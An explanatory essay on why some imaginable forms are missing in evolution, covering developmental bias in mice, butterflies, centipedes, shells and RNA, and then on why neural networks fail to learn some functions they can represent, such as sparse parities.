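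Mice have no premolars, but their embryos briefly form a bud where a premolar might once have grown. In the upper jaw, this bud stayed active longer in the DUHi embryos. When Hayden and colleagues grew upper molars in culture, the bud usually developed into a separate structure in the DUHi samples, whereas most FVB samples formed a single tooth. They also marked bud cells in a third strain and traced their descendants, which ended up at the front of the first molar in the upper jaw. In the lower jaw, the bud merged with the developing molar and contributed to its middle. A change that strengthens the bud in both jaws would therefore lengthen the front of the upper molar in particular.

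The DUHi embryos also varied more than the FVB embryos at the same age, and their adult upper molars seemed to vary more in length, though that evidence was weaker ($p = 0.095$). Inbred mice are nearly identical genetically, so this suggests that the upper molar's development is unstable even without genetic differences. Selection may still have played a part in the island populations, because their elongated molars often accompany larger bodies, and breeders had selected the DUHi strain for body size. Selection could have made the mice larger, while development determined where the molars lengthened.

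### Breeding for the missing form

Artificial selection is a more direct way to find out whether a population can supply a form. The experimenter measures each animal, breeds from those closest to the desired form, and repeats this for many generations. For a single trait, the expected change per generation is

$$R = h^2 S$$

where $S$ is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population, and $h^2$ is the heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on in a predictable way. If $h^2$ is zero, even strong selection will achieve nothing.

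The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has rows of eyespots on its wings. The eyespots develop by the same process, and a butterfly with one large eyespot tends to have other large ones. In 2002, Patrícia Beldade, Kees Koops and Paul Brakefield reported an attempt to break this association by selecting on the size of two forewing eyespots for 25 generations. In some lines they selected for both eyespots to become larger or both smaller, and in others for one to become larger and the other smaller. The eyespots evolved in every selected direction, so the strong correlation between their sizes had not prevented them from evolving separately.

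In a second experiment, published in 2008, Cerisse Allen, Beldade, Bas Zwaan and Brakefield got a different result for colour. According to the summary in *Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution* (Schaerli, Jiménez and colleagues, 2018), selection could make two eyespots both blacker or both more golden, but could not change their colours independently. Selection could make one eyespot larger and the other smaller.

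The contrast between size and colour makes the experiment persuasive. At the start, both traits showed similar correlations between eyespots, so nobody could have predicted from these which trait would resist selection. Allen and her colleagues attributed the difference to how eyespots form. Cells at the centre of an eyespot release a signal that spreads outwards. The strength of the signal, which affects the eyespot's size, is set separately in each eyespot, whereas the colours depend on how the wing tissue responds to the signal, and that response is common to both eyespots. Related species of *Bicyclus* show a similar pattern, with more independence in size than in colour.

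A failed selection experiment shows only that a particular population had no usable variation in the selected direction during the experiment. A larger population might contain a rare mutation that changes one eyespot's colour alone, or one might appear after thousands more generations. A successful experiment is easier to interpret because it rules out an absolute constraint. A weaker bias could still make evolution faster in some directions, as studies of insect wing shape have suggested.

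One of the most consistent negative results comes from attempts to breed fruit flies that favour one side of the body. Individual flies often differ slightly between their left and right sides, for instance in the number of bristles. Maynard Smith and K. C. Sondhi reported in 1960 that they could not breed flies with a consistent difference between the two sides in their ocelli, the small simple eyes on top of the head. Selection for one-sidedness also failed for Jerry Coyne in 1987 and for E. J. Tuinstra and colleagues in 1990. Breeders could find flies with more of a structure on the left, but those flies' offspring had no tendency to favour the left.

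Selection on total bristle number works well in flies, but they seem to lack a way for genes to affect one side and not the other. If cells on both sides receive the same instructions, a mutation that adds a bristle on the left will tend to add one on the right too, and the remaining differences will be accidents of growth that offspring don't inherit. This limit does not apply to every organ. A fly's gut coils in a consistent direction, so the embryo must have some way to distinguish left from right. Nor does the limit apply to every animal, since flatfish have evolved heads with both eyes on one side. Under the 1985 definition, it is therefore a local constraint on certain parts of a fly, not a universal one.

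### Comparing species

Some patterns are so regular that biologists suspect a developmental cause even without an experiment. Centipedes have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, depending on the species, but apart from rare abnormal specimens, adults always have an odd number of pairs. In species where the number varies between individuals, a population might include animals with 47, 49 and 51 pairs but none with 48 or 50.

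Centipedes have an odd number of pairs of legs, which is hard to explain as an adaptation. The explanation would have to show why 47 and 49 pairs are both better than 48, and it would have to apply to centipedes of very different lengths in different habitats. In 2004, Ariel Chipman, Wallace Arthur and Michael Akam reported a likely developmental cause in the coastal centipede *Strigamia maritima*. Along most of the growing embryo, an early gene pattern repeated once for every two future segments, and a stripe for each segment appeared only later. If the embryo adds segments in pairs, its total can change by two but not easily by one. The number of leg pairs is odd because the segment just behind the head carries venom claws instead of walking legs, and counting that segment makes the total even.

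Living centipedes all descend from a common ancestor and may have inherited its way of making segments, so the thousands of species with odd numbers can't be counted as thousands of independent tests. Variation within species is more useful, because an individual with an even number would need only one segment more or fewer than others of its species, and almost none appear. But adult counts alone can't rule out that embryos with even numbers form and die.

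Nearly all mammals, including giraffes, whales and mice, have seven neck vertebrae. The exceptions are sloths and manatees. The number varies a great deal among birds and reptiles, and mammals vary in the number of vertebrae further down the back. At first sight, mammalian development seems unable to produce any number of neck vertebrae but seven.

Frietson Galis argued in 1999 that mammal embryos quite often develop more or fewer than seven neck vertebrae and that selection removes these variants. Hox genes help determine which vertebrae become neck vertebrae and which carry ribs, but they also affect many other parts of the embryo. A mutation or disturbance that changes the number of neck vertebrae is therefore likely to cause other problems, and Galis suggested that these include childhood cancers. In 2006, she and her colleagues examined X-rays of human fetuses and infants who had died,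 along with published data on living people. They looked for ribs on the seventh vertebra, which indicate that it has partly developed as a chest vertebra. Such changes were common in the dead fetuses and infants and often accompanied serious abnormalities. The researchers estimated that almost everyone with such a change dies before having children.

Galis's explanation is partly about selection and partly about development, so the number seven is a doubtful case under the 1985 definition, like the long-lasting body plans that selection preserves by removing harmful mutants. But the number appears to be very hard to change during development without causing harm elsewhere in the body. Embryos with six or eight neck vertebrae do occur, but few are otherwise healthy. Selection eliminates the unhealthy ones, which leaves seven. The extra rib itself need not be harmful.

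The evidence about humans is limited because deceased fetuses are not a random sample of all embryos, and an abnormality that accompanies an extra rib may not have the same cause. Sloths and manatees also show that the number of neck vertebrae can change. Galis and her colleagues later suggested that these animals' slow metabolism made the associated defects less harmful.

Comparisons between species cannot easily show whether development has limited evolution or past selection has shaped development. Species that differ mainly in ways that their development makes easy could result from either. Stansfield and Parsons (2024), in *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, point out that selection can alter development so that it produces more of the variants that were useful in the past. The absence of many conceivable shell forms raises a similar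 problem.

### Mutating two circuits that make the same stripe

An animal has so many interacting genes that it is hard to attribute a missing variant to any one feature of its development. Schaerli and colleagues avoided this problem by building simple gene circuits in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each circuit had three genes and produced a stripe, a band where a gene is active between two regions where it is not. Animal embryos use such stripes to lay out body parts. A signal spreads from one side of the tissue, and only cells that receive a medium amount of it switch on a particular gene.

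Schaerli and colleagues used arabinose, a sugar, in place of the embryo's signal. Both circuits produced a green fluorescent protein and made the bacteria glow most at medium sugar concentrations. In the "opposing gradients" circuit, the output gene is on unless something represses it. One source of repression is strong at high sugar concentrations and the other is strong at low ones, so only cells at medium concentrations glow. In the "concurring gradients" circuit, the output gene is off unless an activator switches it on. Both the activator and a repressor increase with the sugar, and at medium concentrations there is enough activator but not yet too much repressor.

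The researchers introduced random mutations into each circuit's regulatory regions, the stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active. They mutated the regulatory regions of one gene at a time, and each mutant had one to nine mutations. They then picked colonies at random, measured their glow at zero, medium and high sugar, and sorted the results into categories such as "stripe", "increase" (brighter with more sugar), "decrease" and "flat" (equally bright at every concentration).

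The stripe survived in 45.5 per cent of the 215 concurring-gradients mutants but in only 32.9 per cent of the 234 opposing-gradients mutants, so the concurring-gradients circuit was more robust. When the stripe was lost, the two circuits also differed in the new patterns they produced. Among new patterns from the opposing-gradients circuit, "decrease" made up 29.8 per cent and "increase" 15.4 per cent. In the concurring-gradients circuit, "increase" was more common, at 23.0 per cent against 18.1 per cent for "decrease". The clearest difference was in the flat pattern, which occurred in 8.2 per cent of the opposing-gradients mutants and in none of the concurring-gradients mutants.

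The wiring suggests why. In the opposing-gradients circuit, a mutation that stops repressors from acting on the output gene leaves that gene on everywhere, which gives a flat glow. After the same change in the concurring-gradients circuit, the output gene still needs its activator, which increases with the sugar, so the glow increases too. To get a flat pattern, the output gene would have to become active without the activator, or the activator would have to stop depending on the sugar. A few random changes would not easily produce either result.

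This design addresses several problems in the animal studies. The team did not choose mutants by how they glowed, so selection for a useful pattern can't explain the difference. Comparing two circuits also avoids having to define unbiased variation, and both circuits started with the same phenotype in the same kind of cell. The team would still have missed any mutation that stopped the bacteria from growing, because it would have left no colony to pick.

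Finding no flat mutants among 215 does not show that they are impossible. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in nine. The mutations were also confined to the regulatory regions of genes already in the circuit. Evolution can duplicate genes or connect them in new ways, and over a longer period a lineage might change from one kind of circuit to the other, which would change the patterns it could evolve.

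## Why are some imaginable animal forms never found?

Schaerli and colleagues could tell that one circuit never produced a flat pattern because they sorted their mutants into a short list of patterns. A biologist who studies whole animals also needs a list of possible forms before calling any of them missing. The palaeontologist David Raup made one for coiled shells in *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems* (1966). He wrote a rule for drawing them, varied the numbers in it, and compared the drawings with real shells.

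### Raup's cube of shells

Snails, clams, ammonites and brachiopods (clam-like shellfish not closely related to clams) grow their shells by adding material at the open edge. Raup treated a shell as a tube that widens as it winds around an axis, and he described the winding with three numbers.

| Parameter | What it measures | Small value | Large value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whorl expansion, $W$ | How many times larger the spiral gets with each full turn | Many slowly widening coils, as in many ammonites | A shell that flares open in less than one turn, like half a clam |
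| Distance from the axis, $D$ | The distance from the axis to the tube's inner edge, divided by the distance to its outer edge | A tube that reaches almost to the axis | A thin tube around a wide, open centre |
| Translation, $T$ | How far the tube moves along the axis for each unit it moves outwards | A flat spiral, like a coiled rope | A tall spire, as in many snails |

The effect of $W$ compounds. If the tube starts at a distance $r_0$ from the axis, then after $n$ turns its distance is

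$$r_n = r_0 W^n$$

After three turns, the tube is eight times as far from the coiling axis as it started if $W = 2$, but only about 1.7 times as far if $W = 1.2$.

A fourth number, $S$, describes the shape of the tube's opening. Raup could plot three numbers at a time, showing each shell as a point in a block. Biologists call such a space a theoretical morphospace because its axes come from a geometric model, not from a collection of specimens. It therefore includes forms that nobody has ever seen. Similarly, the set of functions that a neural network can represent may include functions that training does not reach.

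Gould, in *The Evolutionary Biology of Constraint*, observed that changing the three numbers can turn a snail into a clam, an ammonite or a brachiopod. Yet the vast majority of possible shells do not occur, and real species cluster in separate regions of the cube. An exact percentage of empty space would mean little, because $W$ has no upper limit. A cube that ends at $W = 100$ would look emptier than one that ends at $W = 10$, even though it would contain every shell in the smaller cube and more. McGhee (2010), in *Evolutionary constraint in theoretical morphospace*, describes the emptiness of many theoretical morphospaces as a surprising result of studying them.

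### Four explanations for an empty region

Alberch considered selection and development as explanations for the gaps in his plot, but there are others. Lineages may not have had time to reach the missing forms, or the gaps may result from the axes the biologist chose. *Workshop report*, Hordijk's account of a meeting on developmental bias, gives the example of reptiles that lived about 230 to 200 million years ago. They fill a plot of their shapes unevenly, but this may be partly because some groups died out before they could evolve other shapes.

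If a form is missing because it works badly, a model of it should perform badly in a test. Sometimes geometry alone shows the problem. Raup pointed out that a clam needs a working hinge between the two halves of its shell, and that the hinge can work only if the whorls, the successive turns of the shell, do not overlap. This explains why no clam has strongly overlapping whorls, though snails and ammonites do.

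If development prevents a form, that form should stay missing even when selection favours it, as independently coloured eyespots did in the butterfly experiment. Extinct animals can't be bred to test this, but fossils show how individuals of one species differed. In many ammonite species, individuals with faint ribs tend to have narrow openings and strongly overlapping coils, while those with strong ribs have broad openings and looser coils. *Learning from beautiful monsters* reports this pattern in distantly related ammonites from the Triassic, Jurassic and Cretaceous periods, and attributes it to constraints from growing a shell at its edge. The recurrence makes a developmental cause plausible, but the fossil record may lack variants that died young, because most fossil shells come from animals that lived long enough to build them.

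If a form is missing only because a group has not had time to evolve it, it should become more likely to appear as the group gets older. Lack of time is therefore hard to rule out as an explanation for a young group but less convincing for one that has existed for hundreds of millions of years. In *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, Vermeij (2015) examined 32 "forbidden" states among organisms with complex cells, including animals and plants. He argued that no constraint on phenotypes is absolute and that most reflect limited time and energy. If so, some forms that seem impossible are missing only because they require too much energy under present conditions.

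Simulations make it easier to separate these causes, because the researcher knows the rules of development. In *Morphological Evolution*, Aaron, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues (2022) evolved simulated robots that grew by adding segments to a branch until there was nowhere left to attach one, and only then started a new branch. They compared the robots' evolution with random walks through the possible numbers of segments and branches. A random walk with a developmental bias was consistent with the early change in the ratio of branches to segments, but not with the slower change in later generations.

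### The ammonoids beyond the curve

Ammonoids, the extinct group that includes the ammonites, are a good test because they left many fossils over more than 300 million years. Most had flat spiral shells, so $T$ is close to zero and a plot of $W$ against $D$ captures much of their shape. Raup found that they filled only a roughly triangular part of this plot.

One edge of the triangle lies near a curve that follows from the geometry. Let $a$ be the distance from the axis to the tube's outer edge. The inner edge is then at $Da$, and one turn earlier the outer edge was at $a/W$. Successive turns touch or overlap only if

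$$Da \le \frac{a}{W}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad W \le \frac{1}{D}$$

If $D = 0.5$, for instance, the turns just touch at $W = 2$ and leave a gap at $W = 3$. A shell with such gaps is weaker and moves through water less easily, which might explain why ammonoids tended to have overlapping turns.

However, a wider range of fossils includes some shells beyond the curve. Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, point out that this region contains members of two older lineages, the Bactritida and Orthocerida, which probably included the ancestors of ammonoids. It also contains heteromorphs, later ammonoids with unusual coiling, which became more common in the Cretaceous. Development could therefore produce the loose forms, and some animals lived successfully in them, so poor performance explains their rarity better than impossibility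 does.

The rest of the triangle is harder to explain. Tendler and his colleagues combined data on 598 ammonoid genera from before the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, 252 million years ago, with data on 392 genera from after it. They divided the genera that came after an earlier extinction, 372 million years ago, into three periods separated by later extinctions. In each period, ammonoids spread over nearly the same triangle. For each pair of periods, the area that the two triangles shared was between 71 and 84 per cent of the area they covered together. Because the survivors repeatedly approached the same edges without crossing them, lack of time cannot easily explain why forms beyond those edges are missing.

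Tendler and his colleagues think the triangle reflects a trade-off between three tasks. A shell that encloses the most space for its material should have a $D$ of about 0.67 and a $W$ of 1, close to one corner. Drag, which they estimated from John Chamberlain's measurements on plexiglass models, is lowest when $D$ is near 0 and $W$ is near 1, close to another corner. The remaining corner has a high $W$, which they suggest allows rapid growth, though they say it might instead help with swimming or with the shell's orientation. On this view, shells inside the triangle are compromises, and a shell outside it could improve at one task without getting worse at the others.

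The agreement is impressive for the first two corners but is weaker evidence for the third, because the researchers chose its task after seeing where the corner was. Functional explanations also compete with each other. Experiments in *Stability–Maneuverability Tradeoffs Provided Diverse Functional Opportunities to Shelled Cephalopods* (2022) suggest that a low $W$ made it easier for the animal to tilt in the water and a high $W$ made it more stable. Okabe and Yoshimura (2017), in *Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails*, explain shell shapes in general by the efficient use of material, but their explanation works only if shell thickness does not grow in proportion to size. With proportional thickness, their calculation gives impossibly tight coils.

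The repeated refilling is also compatible with a developmental bias. The ammonoids that survived each extinction presumably inherited much the same way of building a shell. If that made some combinations of $W$ and $D$ common, it might also have led their descendants back to the same triangle.

### Gaps that come from the axes

Some combinations of measurements are geometrically impossible. For example, a biologist might plot leaves by their area and the length of their outline. Among flat shapes with an outline of length $P$, the circle has the largest area, $P^2/4\pi$, so a leaf with a 10-centimetre outline cannot have an area above about 8 square centimetres. The plot will always have a large empty region because of geometry, not selection or development.

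Raup reduced this problem by finding three independent numbers. In *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual*, Solé regards this as a considerable achievement because earlier researchers had used at least four numbers and struggled to make them independent. But independent axes can still distort the spacing between forms.

Gerber (2017), in *The geometry of morphospaces*, argues that Raup's space is not Euclidean. In a Euclidean space, like an ordinary map, equal distances mean the same thing everywhere. In a space without that property, the spread and spacing of species may not mean much. For example, suppose the tubes of five flat shells take one, two, three, four and five turns to get ten times as far from the coiling axis. The shells are evenly spaced on a scale that counts turns. On Raup's scale, their values of $W$ are 10, 3.2, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.6, so the one-turn shell is far from the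 other four, which are close together. Neither scale is obviously the right one.

Gerber's alternative uses the same measurements but compares the positions of corresponding points on the shells. He recommends it for any analysis of how varied a group is, while keeping Raup's model for describing shells and how they coil. His criticism applies most directly to the size of gaps and to claims that a group has spread or shrunk. Stretching an axis cannot fill an empty region, so shells that no animal has ever had are also missing on Gerber's axes.

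A study's purpose also affects which axes it uses. *Morphological disparity across the K-Pg boundary in mollusk shells* (2026) measured six shell parameters but analysed only two for each group, choosing the pair that best matched shell shape to ecological type. These axes suit a question about ecology but would be a poor basis for deciding what development can produce.

### Similar forms that are hard to reach

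Even a good measure of how similar two forms are may poorly predict how easily one can evolve into the other. Evolutionary biologists use "accessibility" to mean how likely mutation is to turn one phenotype into another.

Because of how animals grow, a form that closely resembles an ancestor can be harder to evolve than one that resembles it less. Plotting an animal's shape at every age gives a path from the young animal to the adult. A descendant that stops developing earlier than its ancestor, or continues for longer, will have an adult form further back or further along that path. A form just to the side of the path may look more like the ancestor's adult, but evolving it would require a change in how the animal grows, not only for how long.

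Gerber and Hopkins (2009) applied this idea to *Zacanthopsis*, a genus of trilobites, extinct sea animals with segmented bodies. In *Mosaic heterochrony and evolutionary modularity* (2011), they reported that the timing of development had changed separately in different parts of the cranidium, the central part of the head shield. Separate timing makes more forms accessible because two parts that vary independently can produce many combinations of shapes, while a head that develops as one unit can vary in timing along only one path.

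Gerber (2014), in *Not all roads can be taken*, used a trilobite example to map which forms development made accessible. Variation was much easier in some directions than in others, and the apparent range of possible forms did not match the forms that were accessible. Changing from one form to another could be easier than changing back, and lineages could reach the same form independently because development made it easy to produce. Since trilobites are extinct, Gerber could not observe their mutations and had to infer accessibility from their development.

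Researchers can directly calculate how mutations affect the shape of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of building block, A, U, G and C, that folds back on itself when certain blocks pair up. The sequence acts as the genotype, and the pattern of pairs with the lowest energy, called the shape, acts as the phenotype. A computer can predict the shape from the sequence, then do the same for every possible single mutation. A sequence of 100 blocks has 300 possible single mutations.

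Most RNA sequences fold into a minority of shapes. Stadler, Stadler and colleagues (2001), in *The Topology of the Possible*, cite a count for chains of 30 blocks made only of G and C. About 1.07 billion sequences fold into 218,820 shapes, and 93.4 per cent of the sequences fold into 10.4 per cent of the shapes. Sequences that fold into the same frequent shape often form a neutral network, in which single mutations lead from one sequence to another without changing the shape.

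Stadler and colleagues define the accessibility of shape $b$ from shape $a$ as

$$A(b \leftarrow a) = \frac{|S(b) \cap \partial S(a)|}{|\partial S(a)|}$$

Here $S(b)$ is the set of sequences that fold into $b$, and $\partial S(a)$ is the set of sequences one mutation outside the network of $a$. If 1,000 sequences border that network and 10 of them fold into $b$, the accessibility of $b$ from $a$ is 0.01.

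The accessibility of $a$ from $b$ may be very different from the accessibility of $b$ from $a$. Fontana's informal chapter *The Topology of the Possible* compares neutral networks to countries. A step across Monaco's land border always leads to France, but a step out of France rarely leads to Monaco.

The same asymmetry affects two RNA shapes that differ only by a short stem, a run of paired blocks that closes off a loop. Forming the loop takes energy, and on average it takes about three adjacent pairs to offset this. A single mutation can therefore create the stem only in a sequence that is already one change away from having all three. But the stem is usually weak in a random sequence that has it, so a mutation that breaks one pair can undo the whole stem. This makes the stem easier to lose than to gain, even though the similarity between the two shapes is the same in both directions.

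Some similar shapes are hard to reach from each other, in either direction. If one side of a stem slides along the other by one position, the molecule looks almost the same, but every base pair in the stem has to change.

A poorly accessible shape can still evolve. A population can drift along its neutral network for many generations without changing shape, until some of its members border the network of a rare shape. A single mutation can then change the shape suddenly. Stadler and colleagues suggest that features of the fossil record such as punctuated change could partly reflect this structure rather than selection alone. Drift also makes some changes hard to reverse. According to *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* (2018), populations tend to get trapped in the common networks because those networks are large and accessibility is unequal.

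Fontana cautions that RNA folding is not a model of how an animal develops, because it has nothing like the networks of genes that regulate an embryo. Folding also follows physical rules that the sequence cannot change, whereas mutations can change development itself. A form that is nearly inaccessible to one animal may therefore evolve easily in its distant descendants.

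## What can neural networks represent but not learn?

Some RNA shapes rarely evolve from similar ones, although sequences that fold into them exist. Similarly, neural networks can represent some functions that training does not find. This happened with the small XOR network, and adding units fixed it. Networks have failed to learn other functions even when they were much larger and trained for longer.

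In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer of S-shaped units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, provided it has enough units. Universal approximation theorems like this one show that suitable weights exist, but not that any procedure will find them. For example, a designer could build a network for 50-bit strings by giving every possible string its own hidden unit and storing the right answer there. This would take about $10^{15}$ units and a complete list of answers, whereas training uses a limited sample of answers and a limited number of steps.

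### Finding three bits among fifty

Parity is a standard example of a function that is easy to represent and hard to learn. Each input is a string of 50 random bits, with zeros and ones equally likely. Someone has secretly chosen $k$ of the 50 positions. The label is $1$ if those positions contain an even number of ones and $-1$ otherwise. XOR is the case where $k = 2$ and there are no other bits.

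A very small network can compute the label. If $k = 3$ and $s$ is the number of ones in the chosen positions, three ReLU units are enough:

$$N = 1 - 2\sigma(s) + 4\sigma(s-1) - 4\sigma(s-2)$$

The output is $1$, $-1$, $1$ and $-1$ when $s$ is 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each unit only has to add up the three chosen bits and ignore the other 47.

The hard part is finding out which bits to add up. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions from 50 and about 10 billion ways to choose 10, and a nearly correct choice does no better than a hopeless one. To see why, write each zero as $1$ and each one as $-1$. The label for a set of positions $S$ is then a product, $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. Suppose the correct positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the guess by the label leaves $x_3x_4$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ each appear twice and cancel. This product is $1$ half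 the time and $-1$ half the time, so the guess is right on exactly half the strings. The same holds for any two different sets:

$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)] = 0 \quad \text{if } S \neq S'$$

This leaves gradient descent with very little to follow. Let $h$ be the target function and $p_w$ the function the network computes with weights $w$. For the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(p_w - h)^2$, the average gradient is

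$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}[p_w \nabla p_w] - \mathbb{E}[h\, \nabla p_w]$$

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures how strongly the target correlates with $\nabla p_w$, the sensitivity of the network's output to its weights. Because the candidate parities are uncorrelated, they act like perpendicular axes, and $\nabla p_w$ cannot point strongly along many of them at once. If its average squared size is at most $G^2$, the squared correlations with all the candidates add up to at most $G^2$. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has an average squared size of at most

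$$\frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved this bound in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) for the squared loss and common classification losses. It holds for any differentiable network, however wide or deep. The part that identifies the target is typically no more than about $1/140$ of $G$ for $k = 3$ and about $1/100{,}000$ for $k = 10$.

They also trained networks to compute the parity of a subset of $d$ bits. Any subset could be the target, so there were $2^d$ candidates. The networks had $10d$ hidden units, more than enough to compute any of these parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ increased, and at around 30 bits it was still at chance after a reasonable training time.

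### Statistical queries and slow success

Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, published in 1998, gives a more general version of this argument. In this model, a learner can query only the average of some quantity over all examples, not individual examples, and each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance $\tau$. Gradient descent resembles such a learner, because a gradient is an average over examples and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) only estimates it.

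A quantity that lies between $-1$ and $1$ can have a correlation larger than $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ parities. The same uninformative answer is within the tolerance for every other parity. If $\tau = 0.1$, each question eliminates at most 100 candidates, so finding the target may take about 200 questions for $k = 3$ and 100 million for $k = 10$.

SGD comes close to this limit when $k$ is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every kind of network and every problem size, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Networks also learned the parity of three bits out of 50. The number of steps needed grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, where $n$ is the length of the string and $\alpha$ is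 a small constant, though the growth was steeper on larger problems.

In most of these runs, the loss hardly changed for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights improved steadily while the loss stayed flat. A random search could also produce a sudden drop, but it would sometimes succeed very early, and none of a million runs did. Suppose that $k = 4$ and a single ReLU unit starts with every weight equal to 1. The gradient for a chosen bit depends on how well the majority value of the whole string predicts the product of the other three chosen bits. For an irrelevant bit, it depends on how well the majority predicts a product of five bits. The majority predicts shorter products better, so the weights on the chosen bits get slightly different gradients. The difference shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and SGD needs many examples to detect it.

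Training can therefore learn the parity of three bits out of 50. It probably can't learn the parity of ten bits on the same budget, though these experiments did not go beyond four bits.

### Targets that come in steps

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. Compare $x_1x_2x_3$ with

$$g(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

The longer function correlates with the single bit $x_1$, so SGD only has to find the first bit among 50 candidates. Once some units respond to $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ produces a gradient that favours $x_2$, and the network then learns $x_3$ in the same way. For the plain parity, none of the three bits helps until the network partly represents the other two.

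Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz turned this into a general condition in *The merged-staircase property* (2022). A function has the property if its products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new variable. They proved that the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network trained with SGD to learn a function of a few bits from a number of examples proportional to the length of the input. $g$ has the property and $x_1x_2x_3$ does not, although the same few units could compute either.

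Someone who already knows the solution can also train a network on its intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a curriculum that breaks a parity into a tree of smaller parities and trains the network on one level at a time, freezing the layers already trained. The paper tests this with a four-layer network on the parity of 16 bits out of 30. There are about 145 million possible sets of 16 bits, compared with 435 possible pairs.

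### Limits on every learner and limits on SGD

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, solves clean parity problems easily. Let $v_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is one of the chosen positions and 0 otherwise. Each labelled string gives an equation in these 50 unknowns, because its label determines whether the sum of the $v_i$ at the positions containing a one is even or odd. Elimination finds all 50 unknowns from about 60 random strings, whether $k$ is 3, 10 or 25.

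If a few labels are wrong, the equations contradict each other and this method fails. Computer scientists believe that every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, and some cryptographic schemes rely on this. Nobody has proved it, and small cases can still be solved by brute force. For ten bits out of 50, a computer could check all 10 billion candidates. A network that fails on noisy parities may therefore be no worse than any other learner, but failure on clean parities suggests that the problem is the training method.

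Even for noiseless parities, uninformative average gradients do not prove that SGD fails. Abbe and Colin Sandon pointed out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples. They and others later built networks on which SGD learns parities by simulating Gaussian elimination. Barzilai and Shamir describe these networks as highly synthetic in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026).

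The statistical-query model can also be too pessimistic, because it allows errors chosen to mislead the learner. For example, when the label is one of $d$ bits, Barzilai and Shamir show that the model predicts a complexity that grows as a power of $d$, whereas SGD on a simple sparse network finds the bit in a number of steps proportional to $\log d$.

They therefore analysed ordinary SGD directly. Their main example is the target $\sin(u \cdot x)$, where $x$ is a vector of $d$ random numbers from a bell curve and $u$ is an unknown weight vector of Euclidean length $\sqrt{d}$. If $d$ is large enough, the loss of a two-layer network almost certainly stays very close to its starting value for at least $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps. This is true even if the hidden units are themselves sine functions, so that a single unit could represent the target. Unless a unit's weights already point in nearly the same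 direction as $u$, the useful part of the gradient is tiny compared with the noise, and the weights change almost at random.

The theorem assumes one example per step, a small learning rate and a particular loss. Its guarantee is also modest at practical sizes, because $e^{d^{1/3}}$ is only about 22,000 steps for $d = 1{,}000$. But it shows that a limit on gradient training can hold without the model's misleading errors, for a target that other methods can learn efficiently.

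All these results depend on how the inputs are distributed. According to *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025), gradients carry little information about the target for any family of nearly pairwise independent functions, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned. In the parity problem, suppose that zeros are three times as common as ones. Each $x_i$ then averages $0.5$, and a guess with two of the three positions right has a correlation of $0.5^2 = 0.25$ with the label. It is right 62.5 per cent of the time, so a partly correct guess now does better than chance.

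### Programs compiled into weights

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits, through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small network updates each position separately. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, so that a solution known to exist can be compared with the one that training finds.

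One of their tasks was to compute the parity of a whole string, so the network didn't have to discover which bits counted. The test was whether a network trained on strings of up to 20 bits could handle strings of 21 to 40. They compiled three programs into network weights, and all three were correct on every test string. They then trained the small networks inside the layers to reproduce each program's intermediate steps on the short strings, leaving the other weights as compiled.

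| Program | Method | Result after training on the program's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, relative positions | Updates a running parity, one bit per layer, using the position to the left | Correct at all tested lengths |
| Sequential, absolute positions | Does the same, but looks up each position by number | Fails on strings longer than those in training |
| Sum and modulo | Counts the ones, then checks whether the count is even | Fails on strings with more ones than those in training |

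The failures occur where short training strings never use part of the program. A string of 20 bits has no position 25 and cannot reach a count of 25, so training leaves the weights that handle those cases undetermined.

Shaw and colleagues also trained several transformers in the ordinary way, on strings and answers alone. All behaved like the sum-and-modulo program in the table. They handled some longer strings but failed on strings with more ones than they had seen in training. Some reused the same weights in every layer and had enough layers to run the sequential program with relative positions, but training did not find it. Both programs fit the short strings, so the result reflects an implicit bias and not a failure to lower the training loss.

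They found a similar gap on SCAN, a set of tasks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Their compiled program solved every example but needed up to 512 layers. Transformers trained in the ordinary way, some with 256 layers in each of their two halves, generalised poorly, and adding layers did not help.

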